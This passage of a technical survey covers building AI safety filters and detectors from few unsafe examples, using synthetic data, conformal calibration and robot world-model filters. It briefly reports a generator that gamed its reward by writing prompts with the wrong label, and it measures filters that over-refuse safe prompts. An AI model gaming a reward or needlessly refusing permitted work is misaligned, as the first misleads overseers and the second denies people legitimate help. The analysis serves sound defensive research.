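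Low AUROC can also mean that the inputs don't contain the information, in which case no boundary would do better. Here they did contain it, since a probe trained on a separate, easy set of labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model. The scores learned from the mostly safe sets therefore missed a better direction in the same activations, which is a shape error. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the easy-set probe reached only 0.67, although an unsupervised probe fitted to the balanced set reached 0.75.

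One-sided training data didn't always hurt performance. In a parallel test on solutions to maths problems, two kinds of unsupervised probe did worse than usual when every training solution was correct, but as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong. Canavan and colleagues call the second result surprising and don't explain it.

### Adding a few unsafe examples

A developer can keep the one-class design and add an extra penalty for known unsafe examples. Yasuno (2023), in *Few-shot 1/a Anomalies Feedback*, does this for photographs of damage and disease. Let H be an image's distance from the centre, averaged over the parts of the image. The loss is

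- H for a normal image;
- −ln(1 − exp(−H)) for an anomalous one.

The first term pulls normal images towards the centre. The second pushes anomalous images away from the centre but has little effect once they are far from it. Its value for an anomalous image is 4.6 at distance 0.01, 0.46 at distance 1 and 0.007 at distance 5. Because the loss is averaged over all images, ten anomalous ones among 10,000 have limited influence. Yasuno found that accuracy rose with the share of anomalous images up to a point, after which adding more brought no real gain.

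*Outlier exposure*, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, needs no real unsafe examples. The developer collects a large pool of inputs from unrelated sources, treats them as outliers, and trains the detector to separate them from the safe ones:

average loss on safe examples + λ × average loss on outliers

λ sets how much the outliers count. Because each group has its own average, the outliers keep their influence however many safe examples there are. The learner can use them to find which differences from the safe data matter. In the example with two safe clouds, a few outliers near (0, 0) would show that a single circle is wrong, but outliers far outside both clouds would not. Ganguly and colleagues object that someone has to anticipate the threats to choose useful outliers.

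### When supervised learning takes over

In *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026) examined how many unsafe examples are needed before labels become useful. They simulated a factory with training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which 0.5% (5 to 50) were faulty. The goal was to catch as many faults as possible with 1% false alarms. Because they knew the probability distributions behind the simulated data, they could calculate that an ideal detector would miss 7.4% of faults with two features and 15% with ten. Its AUROC was 0.99 in both cases, so small differences in AUROC can correspond to large differences in the share of faults missed.

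They compared 14 detectors. These are the ranges of AUROC that covered 95% of runs for four of them:

| Detector | 2 features, 5 faults | 2 features, 50 faults | 10 features, 5 faults | 10 features, 50 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (one-class) | 0.974–0.984 | 0.981–0.985 | 0.954–0.975 | 0.969–0.974 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.479–0.844 | 0.828–0.838 | 0.946–0.957 | 0.950–0.955 |
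| XGBOD (semi-supervised) | 0.953–0.982 | 0.968–0.985 | 0.870–0.963 | 0.967–0.981 |
| Support vector machine (supervised) | 0.155–0.948 | 0.976–0.987 | 0.355–0.922 | 0.948–0.975 |

The nearest-neighbour detector scores an input by its distance to the closest healthy examples. XGBOD gives the scores of several one-class detectors to a supervised learner as extra features. With five faults, the supervised support vector machine was sometimes much worse than guessing. With 50 faults, it ranked highest on average among the 14 methods on two features, and XGBOD ranked highest on ten features.

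Wheat and colleagues then varied the number of faults separately from the number of healthy examples. With two features, one-class methods performed best with up to 20 faults and supervised methods with 50 or more, with mixed results in between. With ten features, one-class methods performed best with up to 30 faults and semi-supervised methods with 40 or more. Adding healthy examples made little difference.

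The two-feature results also show how gap filling can cause errors. The healthy data formed three clusters in a row, and the faults formed a ring around the middle one, partly in the gaps. The one-class support vector machine did poorly, probably because, at the settings Wheat and colleagues tried, similarity faded too slowly with distance to keep neighbouring clusters apart. The deep data description did even worse, with AUROC between 0.35 and 0.47. The two outer clusters were further from the overall centre than most faults. If the three clusters were equally common, the outer two held two thirds of the healthy examples, so ranking by distance from the centre would give an AUROC of about a third.

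The crossover at 20 to 50 faults is a rough guide at best. Wheat and colleagues compared the best detector of each type in each run, judged on the test data, which a factory couldn't do in advance. With 1,000 examples and two features, the detector that looked best in validation could have a test AUROC as much as 0.48 lower than expected. The one-class detectors trained on healthy data only, but Wheat and colleagues used fault labels to tune the detectors' settings, so they also relied on unsafe examples.

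The simulated test faults also came from the same ring as the training faults. New kinds of fault would favour one-class methods for longer, depending on how much they resemble the old ones. Feng and colleagues tested this by training their guard on six of the seven kinds of failure and testing it on the seventh. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the share caught rose from 14% to 70% for scheming conversations, but only from 0% to 0.3% for insecure code.

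## How well do synthetic unsafe examples stand in for real ones?

A developer who has few unsafe examples can generate *synthetic* ones. Unlike a copy of a real example, a synthetic example can fall where no real example does, so it can change the boundary's shape as well as its offset. The new shape is better only if real unsafe inputs also occur where the synthetic examples fall.

### Filling in between known cases

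SMOTE makes each new example from two old ones. It takes a known unsafe example x, picks one of its nearest unsafe neighbours x′ (usually from the closest five), and places the new example at

x + u(x′ − x)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1.

Suppose safe inputs form a cloud around (0, 0), and the developer knows three unsafe examples, at (4, 0), (6, 0) and (5, 3). If SMOTE starts from (4, 0) and uses (5, 3) as the neighbour with u = 1/3, it places the new example at (4.33, 1). Every other new example also lies on a side of the triangle, so a thousand of them would only trace its outline. Suppose real unsafe inputs also occur at (3, 0), closer to the safe cloud, and at (0, 5), in another direction. SMOTE has added examples within the known unsafe region without extending it, so the nearest unsafe training examples to these two inputs are still (4, 0) and (5, 3).

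The new points also tend to lie closer to the triangle's centre. Their average squared distance from it is half that of the original three points. A learner that uses the new points to estimate the spread of unsafe inputs will underestimate it.

Interpolation can place synthetic unsafe examples among safe ones when the real unsafe examples form separate groups. Suppose nine unsafe examples sit near (4, 0) and one sits alone at (−4, 0), on the other side of the safe cloud. Every new point interpolated between the lone example and its nearest unsafe neighbours then lies on a line through the cloud. About a quarter of these points land within one standard deviation of the cloud's centre, which trains the filter to refuse the most ordinary safe inputs.

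### Sampling where the safe data thin out

Feature-space generation needs no unsafe examples. The developer converts safe inputs to features, fits a bell curve to them, draws random points from the curve and keeps only those in its tails. The developer then trains the model to treat these points as unsafe. Virtual outlier synthesis, which Du and colleagues proposed in 2022, works this way.

In the previous section, a circle of radius 3.03 held 99% of a round cloud of safe inputs. If the developer keeps the outermost 1% of the draws as synthetic unsafe examples, they all lie outside this circle. If the developer also gives them the same total weight in training as the safe examples, they outweigh the safe examples outside the circle by 100 to 1. The best classifier for these data therefore accepts everything within the circle and refuses everything else.

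A one-class method set to a 1% false alarm rate draws the same circle as a classifier trained on synthetic unsafe examples, so the two methods make the same errors. Both put the boundary where the safe data end, whether or not there is anything dangerous beyond it.

### Writing examples from a policy

A language model can write unsafe examples unlike any known case, as long as someone can describe what to write. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used this approach to train filters that stop a chatbot from helping with chemical weapons. They started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing restricted content, such as how to obtain controlled chemicals, and permitted content, such as school chemistry. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then wrote requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers.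 The researchers filtered out accidental refusals, then created more examples by translating and paraphrasing the remaining ones and applying known jailbreak techniques to them.

The harmless examples written from the constitution reduced misses as well as false alarms. When Sharma and colleagues trained filters without them, keeping only a fixed pool of other harmless text, the filters caught far fewer attacks. The researchers choose thresholds that keep false alarms under a limit. A filter that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a higher threshold to stay under that limit, so it misses more attacks.

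Harmless examples can also be too close to the boundary. The team left out some harmless examples from an automated attack generator because they resembled the restricted categories so closely that they only added noise.

How often the filters blocked harmless chemistry depended on how advanced it was:

| Harmless inputs | Blocked by the filters |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot conversations | 0.38% more than without them |
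| General chemistry exam questions | 1.5% |
| Real users' chemistry questions | 3.4% more than without them |
| Expert-level chemistry questions | 26% |

The permitted list mostly covers everyday and school topics, such as cooking, batteries and soap. Expert questions therefore fall between the harmless examples and the harmful ones, which may be why the filters refuse so many. Sharma and colleagues attribute the refusals to the filters' limited understanding of chemistry, and found that larger filters generally refused fewer expert questions while catching the same share of attacks. Both explanations could be right. The filters in the table used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, so current models may well do better.

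### A harmless twin for every harm

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a chatbot prompt filter trained on data from a much broader policy, with 2,940 subcategories. Of the 1,259,451 records, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subcategory, and 17% are ordinary harmless prompts.

The developers' main technique, at a company called Astroware AI, is to pair each harmful subcategory with a harmless counterpart that has the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose. For example, a request for help with arson and a question about investigating it might both mention accelerants and ignition points. The harmless version takes one of nine angles, including law, history and detection. The developers also apply the same disguises, such as role play or unusual encodings, to both harmful and harmless examples, so that a disguise alone doesn't reveal the label.

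Suppose the word "accelerant" appears in 90% of arson requests and in one in 1,000 ordinary safe prompts. The word alone raises the log-odds of harm by ln 900, or about 6.8, which could easily get a fire investigator's request refused. If the word is equally common in the safe and unsafe halves of the pairs, it doesn't help distinguish them, and the classifier has to use the rest of the prompt.

Pairing also sets the ratio of harmful to harmless examples at about one to one in every topic, which real traffic won't match. Suppose one topic has 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, and another has ten harmful requests for each harmless one. Training on pairs overstates the log-odds of harm by 6.9 in the first topic and understates them by 2.3 in the second. The filter will flag too many ambiguous prompts in the first topic and too few in the second, and no single threshold can correct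 both errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* has a separate threshold for each of its output labels. Those could correct both errors, but only if the examples used to set them reflect how common harm is in each topic in real traffic.

### Should synthetic examples be close to real ones?

Synthetic examples that closely resemble real ones are more likely to have the right label, but they give the learner less new information. In *GRAID*, Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025) try to get both accurate labels and new information with a two-stage method that starts with 600 real texts for each of several categories of harm.

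In the first stage, a language model learns to rebuild a text from its category and a single vector, the sum of the vectors for its words. Besides the usual loss for predicting the text, training includes the penalty

3 × Σ w_i d_i

Here d_i is the distance from the target vector to the i-th word of the output, and the weights w_i are proportional to exp(−d_i), so the closest words count most. The vector doesn't contain enough information to recover the text exactly, so the model produces a variation on it.

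In the second stage, another language model rewrites the texts. Software rejects rewrites that are too similar to the original, and a judge model checks that the category hasn't changed. If a rewrite fails, the judge explains why and the rewriting model tries again.

Rad and colleagues then trained a small text classifier, ModernBERT, on each version of the data and measured its F1 on two collections of harmful text:

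| Training data | BeaverTails | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 600 real texts per category | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Plus 600 first-stage variations | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Plus 1,200 checked rewrites | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Same, with unchecked rewrites | 0.63 | 0.76 |

On BeaverTails, nearly all the gain came from the first stage, and adding unchecked rewrites reversed part of it. But these scores probably don't measure how well the classifier separates safe text from unsafe text. In every row except the WildGuard baseline, the overall F1 equals the plain average of the F1 scores for four categories of harm, which suggests that there was no safe category. If so, the synthetic texts helped the classifier tell one kind of harm from another, but it is unknown whether they would help it tell harmful texts from harmless ones.

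In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) tested how well a small filter built at Apple could tell safe from unsafe. Without synthetic data, it had an F1 of 0.49 on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Adding 100,000 synthetic prompts raised this to 0.59, but adding a million raised it only to 0.55. When they kept only the synthetic prompts that closely resembled real ones from ToxicChat, F1 rose to 0.77.

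Resemblance to real prompts helped a lot, but the real prompts used for filtering came from the same collection as the test. Such a filter would also remove any synthetic example of a new kind of harm. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, synthetic data raised F1 from 0.63 to at most 0.66. Ilin and colleagues suspect the benchmark includes harms their training data didn't cover.

Broader coverage may help on OpenAI's benchmark. The smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model scored 0.84 on it, while the best of the other open filters compared scored 0.81. The developers used the training portions of four of the seven benchmarks in the comparison as models of style or as hard examples, but OpenAI's benchmark isn't among their listed sources of training data. The comparison with the Apple filter doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because that filter used a different and smaller underlying model.

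Ilin and colleagues also trained a generator on prompts that were hard for the filter to classify, then added its output to the filter's training data. F1 on ToxicChat fell from 0.69 to 0.57, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures ranking across all thresholds, rose from 0.74 to 0.78. The new examples improved the filter's ranking but left its threshold in a worse place, which is an offset error.

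The generator was then rewarded directly for prompts the filter got wrong. An easy way to earn this reward is to write a safe prompt when asked for an unsafe one, or the reverse, and the generator did so. After a second round, F1 had fallen to 0.47 and the ranking was worse than at the start.

### Learning the generator instead of the harm

Generated text differs from human text in vocabulary and structure, and classifiers learn these differences. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that an outsider can often tell whether a classifier's training data included generated text. They gave the classifier 200 generated texts and measured its average confidence in the correct labels. If this was above a threshold, set using classifiers whose training data they knew, they concluded that the training data included generated text. They were right about 87% of the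 time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

Wu and colleagues tested classifiers on film reviews, news topics and spam, and did not test safety filters. Their classifiers did about as well on real text as classifiers trained on real data, so learning the distinctive features of generated text did little visible harm. But every class in those experiments included generated text, so those features didn't reveal the label.

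If a developer generates only the unsafe examples, a classifier can learn to detect generated text instead of unsafe content. Suppose a training set has 10,000 real safe prompts, 10,000 generated unsafe ones and ten real unsafe ones. A classifier that labels whatever looks generated as unsafe makes only ten errors in 20,010, but it misses every real unsafe prompt. On a test set with the same mixture, it would miss only 0.1% of the unsafe prompts.

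In an early version of *HaloGuard 1.0*, the developers translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. The filter learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

The remedy is to generate safe examples as well as unsafe ones. Astroware's team now translates harmless prompts too, and its generator imitates the length and tone of real ones. This has only partly worked. The smaller released model refuses 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1% in English on the same test. The developers blame a shortage of harmful examples in those languages, but their own figures don't fit that explanation. Harmful prompts make up an even smaller share of the training data in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the model refuses 22.5% of safe prompts.

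Synthetic safe and unsafe examples can be too easy to tell apart. Wu and colleagues found clearer boundaries between classes in generated text than in real text, probably because the generator was given the label before it wrote the text. A filter that learns from such text is trained on few ambiguous cases, and testing it on more of the same text will overstate how well it works.

### When real and synthetic data are mixed

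It seems natural to expect that adding synthetic examples to real ones can't do much harm. Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found an exception in a different field. They trained a tree ensemble to tell network attacks from normal traffic using real records, synthetic records or both, and always tested it on real traffic. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the two classes:

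| Data set | Real only | Synthetic only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Kitsune | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.96 |

On CICIDS2017, training on a mix of real and synthetic records gave worse results than training on either alone. Vela and Pellicer attribute this to class balance, since normal traffic made up about 78% of the mixed training set but 60% of the synthetic one. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because CICIDS2017 itself is about 80% normal traffic, and training on the real records alone gave the best result. Going from 60% to 78% also multiplies the odds that a record is normal by only about 2.4, which should hardly matter to a classifier that separates the classes so well.

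The other two data sets show the opposite pattern. Mixtures worked as well as real data, and synthetic data alone worked very poorly. On UNSW-NB15, the same generation method produced a very permissive boundary, and the classifier trained on synthetic data caught only 20% of attacks. The reported scores imply that it also flagged about 16% of normal traffic, so it was barely better than flagging records at random. On Kitsune the boundary was very conservative, and the classifier caught every attack but flagged about 94% of normal traffic.

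Vela and Pellicer think synthetic training works when the data have at least 30 numeric features. The results on CICIDS2017, which has 78, and Kitsune, which has seven, fit this explanation, but the result on UNSW-NB15, which has 45, does not. It is hard to tell from three data sets why synthetic training works on some and not others. A developer would need real attacks to find out whether it works on their own data.

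### What would show that the boundary is in the right place?

A higher score on familiar test data is weak evidence that synthetic unsafe examples stand in well for real ones, because some of the gain may come only from a shift in the boundary's offset, which resampling can also produce. A fairer comparison would take a filter trained with synthetic examples and one trained without them, set both to the same false alarm rate on real safe inputs, and count how many real unsafe inputs each misses.

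Those unsafe inputs should include kinds that nobody generated. A developer could remove one kind of harm from the policy before generating any examples, then test the filter on real cases of that harm. If the filter catches more of them than one trained without synthetic data, the synthetic examples have taught it something about harms they were not designed to cover.

Someone who didn't write a filter's safety policy should label its test cases. Astroware's team reviewed 1,420 errors that its filter made on English benchmarks and concluded that in 77% of the apparent misses, the benchmark was wrong and the prompt was safe. Some of their examples are convincing, such as "Tell me a joke about men", which a benchmark had labelled harmful. But the reviewers judged the prompts by the same policy used to generate the training data. If that policy leaves out a kind of harm, the filter will miss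 it and the reviewers will count the miss as correct.

To check whether the filter reacts to signs that a model wrote the text, a developer could have a language model paraphrase real safe and unsafe prompts without changing what they ask for. If the paraphrases consistently score higher than the originals, the filter is reacting partly to those signs. The real safe inputs should also include hard ones, such as expert chemistry questions, because a test on ordinary conversations would have missed most of the false alarms that Sharma and colleagues found.

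All of these tests need real unsafe cases, which the developer lacked to begin with. A few dozen are enough to show that a boundary is badly wrong, but not to confirm that it is very good. If a filter catches 30 of 30 real cases of a new kind, its true miss rate for that kind could still be nearly 10%.

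## How should a conservative threshold be set from few unsafe examples, and what does it cost?

A developer can set a trained filter's threshold using its scores on examples kept out of training. *Conformal calibration* does this in a way that bounds an error rate, whatever the distribution of the scores. The bound applies to false alarms if those examples are safe and to misses if they are unsafe.

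Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, 2025) calibrated a failure detector on successful runs of robot arms that fold towels and move objects. The detector scores how unusual each moment of a run looks, and they set its threshold so that at most a chosen share of successful runs would ever cross it. This limits false alarms but, as with any one-class method, doesn't limit the share of failures missed. With the best-performing score for each task, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. At 76%, the miss rate and the false alarm rate add up to 48 percentage points, so a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would miss about 43% of failures.

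### How many unsafe examples does a miss level take?

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) instead uses unsafe examples to calibrate systems that warn drivers of collisions and predict when a robot will drop an object. A short proof shows that this bounds how often they miss unsafe cases.

Take n held-out unsafe examples and one new unsafe input. Suppose their n + 1 scores are *exchangeable*, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. The new input is then equally likely to have the lowest score, the second lowest and so on, each with probability 1/(n + 1). If the filter refuses everything that scores at least as high as the lowest held-out example, it misses the new input only when that input has the lowest score of all. With the threshold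 at the k-th lowest held-out score, the probability of a miss is k/(n + 1). Keeping this at or below a miss level d requires k ≤ d(n + 1), and k is at least 1, so

n ≥ 1/d − 1

The score can be anything, as long as the developer fixes it before looking at the held-out examples.

| Miss level | Fewest unsafe examples, average guarantee | Miss rate that no misses in that many trials still allows, at 95% confidence | Fewest unsafe examples, 95% guarantee |
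|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 28% | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 15% | 59 |
| 2% | 49 | 5.9% | 149 |
| 1% | 99 | 3.0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.3% | 2,995 |

A developer with fewer examples than the second column requires can keep the bound only by refusing some inputs regardless of their score. For rules that use only the order of the scores, Luo and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate is at least 1 − (n + 1)d. With ten unsafe examples, a threshold at the lowest score misses 9.1% of unsafe inputs on average. Lowering that to 2% would require refusing 78% of all inputs at random. A developer who assumed that unsafe scores follow a bell curve could place the threshold below the lowest unsafe score, but the bound would then depend on that assumption.

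The average guarantee is an average over many possible sets of 49 examples, but a real developer has only one set. When the threshold is set at the lowest of n scores, the true miss rate exceeds a value q only if all n examples scored above the lowest-scoring fraction q of unsafe inputs, which has probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With 49 examples, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 2%, and a 5% chance that it is above 5.9%.

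The same formula applies to testing a finished filter, which gives the third column, and to the "pessimistic" threshold in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, which is set at the lowest score of 100 harmful texts. On new texts like those 100, this threshold misses about 1% on average, but a miss rate of almost 3% would not be surprising.

Luo and colleagues think an average guarantee is enough for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but may be less reassuring to a company with a large fleet. Their reason is that warning failures can be correlated. Another, simpler reason is that if every car uses the same threshold, an unlucky calibration set affects the whole fleet.

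### A guarantee for the threshold actually chosen

*Neyman-Pearson classification* keeps misses below a limit while raising as few false alarms as possible. The limit has to hold for the specific threshold the developer chooses, with a set confidence such as 95%.

Choosing a threshold whose measured miss rate is just within the limit doesn't reliably keep the true rate within it, because the true rate is about as likely to be above the measured one as below it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on 1,000 simulated data sets with a limit of 5%, and only about half of the thresholds met the limit. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review, notes that training with cost weights doesn't reliably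 keep the true rate within a limit either.

The "umbrella algorithm" that Tong and colleagues propose works with any score. It uses half of the unsafe examples, with all the safe ones, to train the score, and keeps the other half to set the threshold. If the threshold is the r-th lowest of n held-out unsafe scores, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds d is at most

Σ C(n, j) dʲ (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to r − 1

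The developer picks the largest r that keeps this probability at or below 5%. With r = 1 the sum is (1 − d)ⁿ, which gives the minimum

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − d)

and the last column of the table. (For a 10% limit, Tong and colleagues print 45 instead of 29, apparently because they swapped two examples.) *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) adds that only the held-out examples count towards this minimum. The examples used for training affect how many false alarms the filter raises. The algorithm is still in use, for instance in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), where the defaults are a 10% limit and 90% confidence. Those take 22 held-out examples.

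Luo and colleagues say that a high-confidence guarantee requires a number of unsafe examples proportional to 1/d², where d is the allowed error rate, while a guarantee that holds on average requires a number proportional to 1/d. By their formula, limiting the error rate to 2% with 95% confidence takes about 3,700 unsafe examples. But that formula uses a general-purpose inequality that is very loose for small error rates. The exact calculation gives 149, about three times as many as the average guarantee requires.

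Neither guarantee depends on how common unsafe inputs are, so a developer can calibrate on deliberately collected unsafe examples. In an example from *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), the more important class starts out as common as the other and then becomes half as common. Its error rate stays at 5% with the Neyman-Pearson threshold but rises from 16% to 26% with the threshold that maximizes accuracy.

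Tong and colleagues also applied their method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, with 60 onsets among 6,365 observations. Holding out half of the onsets to set the threshold gives 30 examples, so at 90% confidence the limit on missed onsets can't be set below about 7%. They suggest that a limit of 20% might be reasonable for analysts who want false alarms below 40%.

### What few examples cost in false alarms

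The airport scanner from the first section shows what these guarantees cost. Its scores follow N(0,1) for harmless bags and N(3,1) for unsafe ones. The table gives the average false alarm rate if the designer knows both curves exactly, and if the designer sets the threshold at the lowest of the fewest unsafe examples that each guarantee permits:

| Miss level | Curves known | Average guarantee | 95% guarantee |
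|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 10% | 19% |
| 2% | 17% | 24% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 54% | 59% | 70% |

With few unsafe examples, this boundary becomes more conservative, while the boundary halfway between the nearest safe and unsafe examples becomes more permissive. More unsafe examples reduce the false alarms. With 598 of them, the 95% guarantee at a 2% level would mean about 24% false alarms instead of 37%.

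Holding examples out also leaves fewer for training. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) avoid this by using a score simple enough to train and calibrate on the same examples. In its basic form, their warning system for a small drone flags any state within a distance r of a recorded failure. To choose r, they measure the distance from each of the N failures to its nearest neighbour among the others, then take the k-th smallest of these distances, where k is (N + 1)(1 − d) rounded up and d is the target miss level. With 25 failures, the lowest possible miss level is 1/26, or 3.8%. They also tested a random forest calibrated on ten of the 25 failures. It distinguished safe flights from unsafe ones about as well, but its lowest possible miss level was 1/11, or 9.1%.

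A poor score raises the false alarm rate more than a small sample does. In Luo's test with a robot gripper, a 5% miss level led to false alarms on 11% of successful grasps. When random numbers replaced the score, the miss rate stayed within its bound, but the system raised alarms on 90–95% of successful grasps.

### How much a representation forces a filter to refuse

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured how far a robot's internal representation limits its safety filter. The robot plans with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action. An encoder compresses the camera images and sensor readings into a list of numbers called the *latent*. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have the same latent, a filter that reads only the latent must treat any given action the same way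 in both.

Two images almost never produce exactly the same latent, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and actions into cells. They define the *overlap* as the share of safe cases whose cell also contains an unsafe case. To accept none of the unsafe cases in the data, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every cell that contains one, but it can accept all the others. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe cases that such a filter must refuse. For example, if 300 of 1,000 safe cases share a cell with an unsafe case, the overlap is 30%, and the filter must refuse those 300 safe cases.

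The overlap depends on cell size. A single cell holding every case would give 100%, and a separate cell for each case would give zero, so the measure is useful only for comparing latents at the same resolution.

In the test, a planner steered a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze. A block sat in a randomly chosen square, visible to the camera but not detectable from the ball's position and speed readings. The filter checked each action, a series of five pushes, and applied the brake if it rejected the action. An action was a hazard if the ball would touch a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that followed. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions. About 17% of the actions were hazards, so unsafe examples were not rare.

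Mootz and colleagues compared three designs:

- a classifier that reads the planner's own latent, from an encoder trained without safety labels;
- a classifier that reads a jointly trained latent, from a world model whose training included the safety labels;
- a classifier that reads the latent of a separate encoder, trained only on the safety labels.

They calibrated each filter to a 2% miss level on 598 held-out hazards, with the threshold at the 11th lowest score. They then ran the planner with each filter (using a different classifier for the separate encoder in those runs):

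| | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs ending in a wall contact | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Runs ending in a block contact | 3% | 1% | 1% |

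Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of reachable goals, but 37% of runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The separate encoder removed most of these contacts without reducing the number of goals reached. The other two filters had fewer wall contacts, partly because they stopped the planner in most runs.

The trained filters refused safe actions at rates far below the overlap because they could make different decisions within a cell. The overlap was also only a rough guide to refusals, since the jointly trained latent had slightly less overlap than the planner's but slightly more refusals. Some of the difference between designs probably comes from how well each classifier learned. A filter given the full state of the simulation, including the block's position, had all the relevant information but refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the separate encoder. Mootz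 and colleagues say that their figures don't show what the best possible classifier could do, and they tested only one maze and one world model.

### How an average hides a permissive boundary

The filter on the planner's latent met its 2% target while accepting 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. Both figures can be true because the overall miss rate is a weighted average:

overall miss rate = Σ (share of hazards of each kind × miss rate for that kind)

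An overall miss rate of 1.8% is possible even with a 15.3% miss rate on any one kind of hazard that makes up less than about 12% of the total. A kind that makes up 2% of hazards could go undetected every time without pushing the overall miss rate above a 2% bound.

Further tests showed that the planner's latent had lost information about the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter rejected the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted it in both in the other 116. The boundary was conservative enough to meet the target for walls, but it had the wrong shape for the block.

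A developer who knows about the block can calibrate on block hazards separately. Luo's method builds on a version of conformal prediction that does this and gives a separate guarantee for each category. A 2% level then takes 49 examples of each kind. If block hazards are 12% of all hazards, the developer needs about 400 hazards in total to get 49 block hazards. The kind of hazard isn't known when the filter runs, so the filter also has to use the lowest of the separate thresholds for every input.

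If the latent lacks the necessary information, a lower threshold catches hidden hazards only by also refusing safe cases that look the same. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot tip opaque bottles, some full of rice and some empty. Using the camera alone, the world model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the actions that caused one. To catch those spills, a filter that relies on the camera has to refuse many of the same movements with an empty bottle. Kim and colleagues found that calibration made the robot safer but more conservative.

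### Which miss level is worth its price?

Mootz and colleagues also report how many safe actions each filter refused at other miss levels:

| Miss level | Fewest hazards needed | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 9 | 11% | 11% | 7% |
| 5% | 19 | 20% | 20% | 11% |
| 2% | 49 | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| 1% | 99 | 40% | 43% | 21% |
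| 0.5% | 199 | 56% | 54% | 25% |
| 0.2% | 499 | 67% | 64% | 28% |

At a 20% miss level, the choice of latent makes no difference. At 0.2%, the filters on the first two latents refuse about two thirds of safe actions, while the filter on the third refuses 28%.

Choosing a miss level such as 2% because it sounds strict doesn't give the best balance between misses and unnecessary refusals. In the maze, about 168 of every 1,000 actions are hazards. With the planner's latent, moving from a 5% level to 2% prevents about five misses per 1,000 actions and adds about 89 refusals of safe actions, which is worthwhile if a miss is at least 18 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. If only 1% of actions were hazards, the same change would prevent 0.3 misses and add 106 refusals, so a miss would have to be about 350 times as bad. With the separate encoder, it would have to be about 155 times as bad. As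 unsafe cases become rarer, a fixed miss level is more likely to refuse too many safe actions for the misses it prevents.

With 598 calibration hazards and the threshold at the 11th lowest score, there is about a 35% chance that the true miss rate is above 2%. Setting the threshold at the seventh lowest score, as the Neyman-Pearson rule requires, would have reduced that chance, but more safe actions would have been refused.

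### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

All of these guarantees assume that the unsafe inputs encountered in use resemble the held-out ones. The filter can undermine this assumption, because a planner whose action is refused will try another. If each variation of a hazardous action independently has a 2% chance of getting through, a planner that keeps trying variations has an 87% chance of getting one accepted within 100 attempts.

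Feldman and colleagues saw a related effect in simulated drone flights. The original policy crashed in 52% of flights. They calibrated a warning region on 25 crashes and constrained the policy to plan routes around it, but the crash rate fell only to 32% because the drone now crashed in places the region didn't cover, mostly at the corners of obstacles. In another version, they left the original policy unchanged until the first alarm, then steered the drone towards a route that had been safe before. This kept the calibration valid up to the alarm, and the crash rate fell to 14%.

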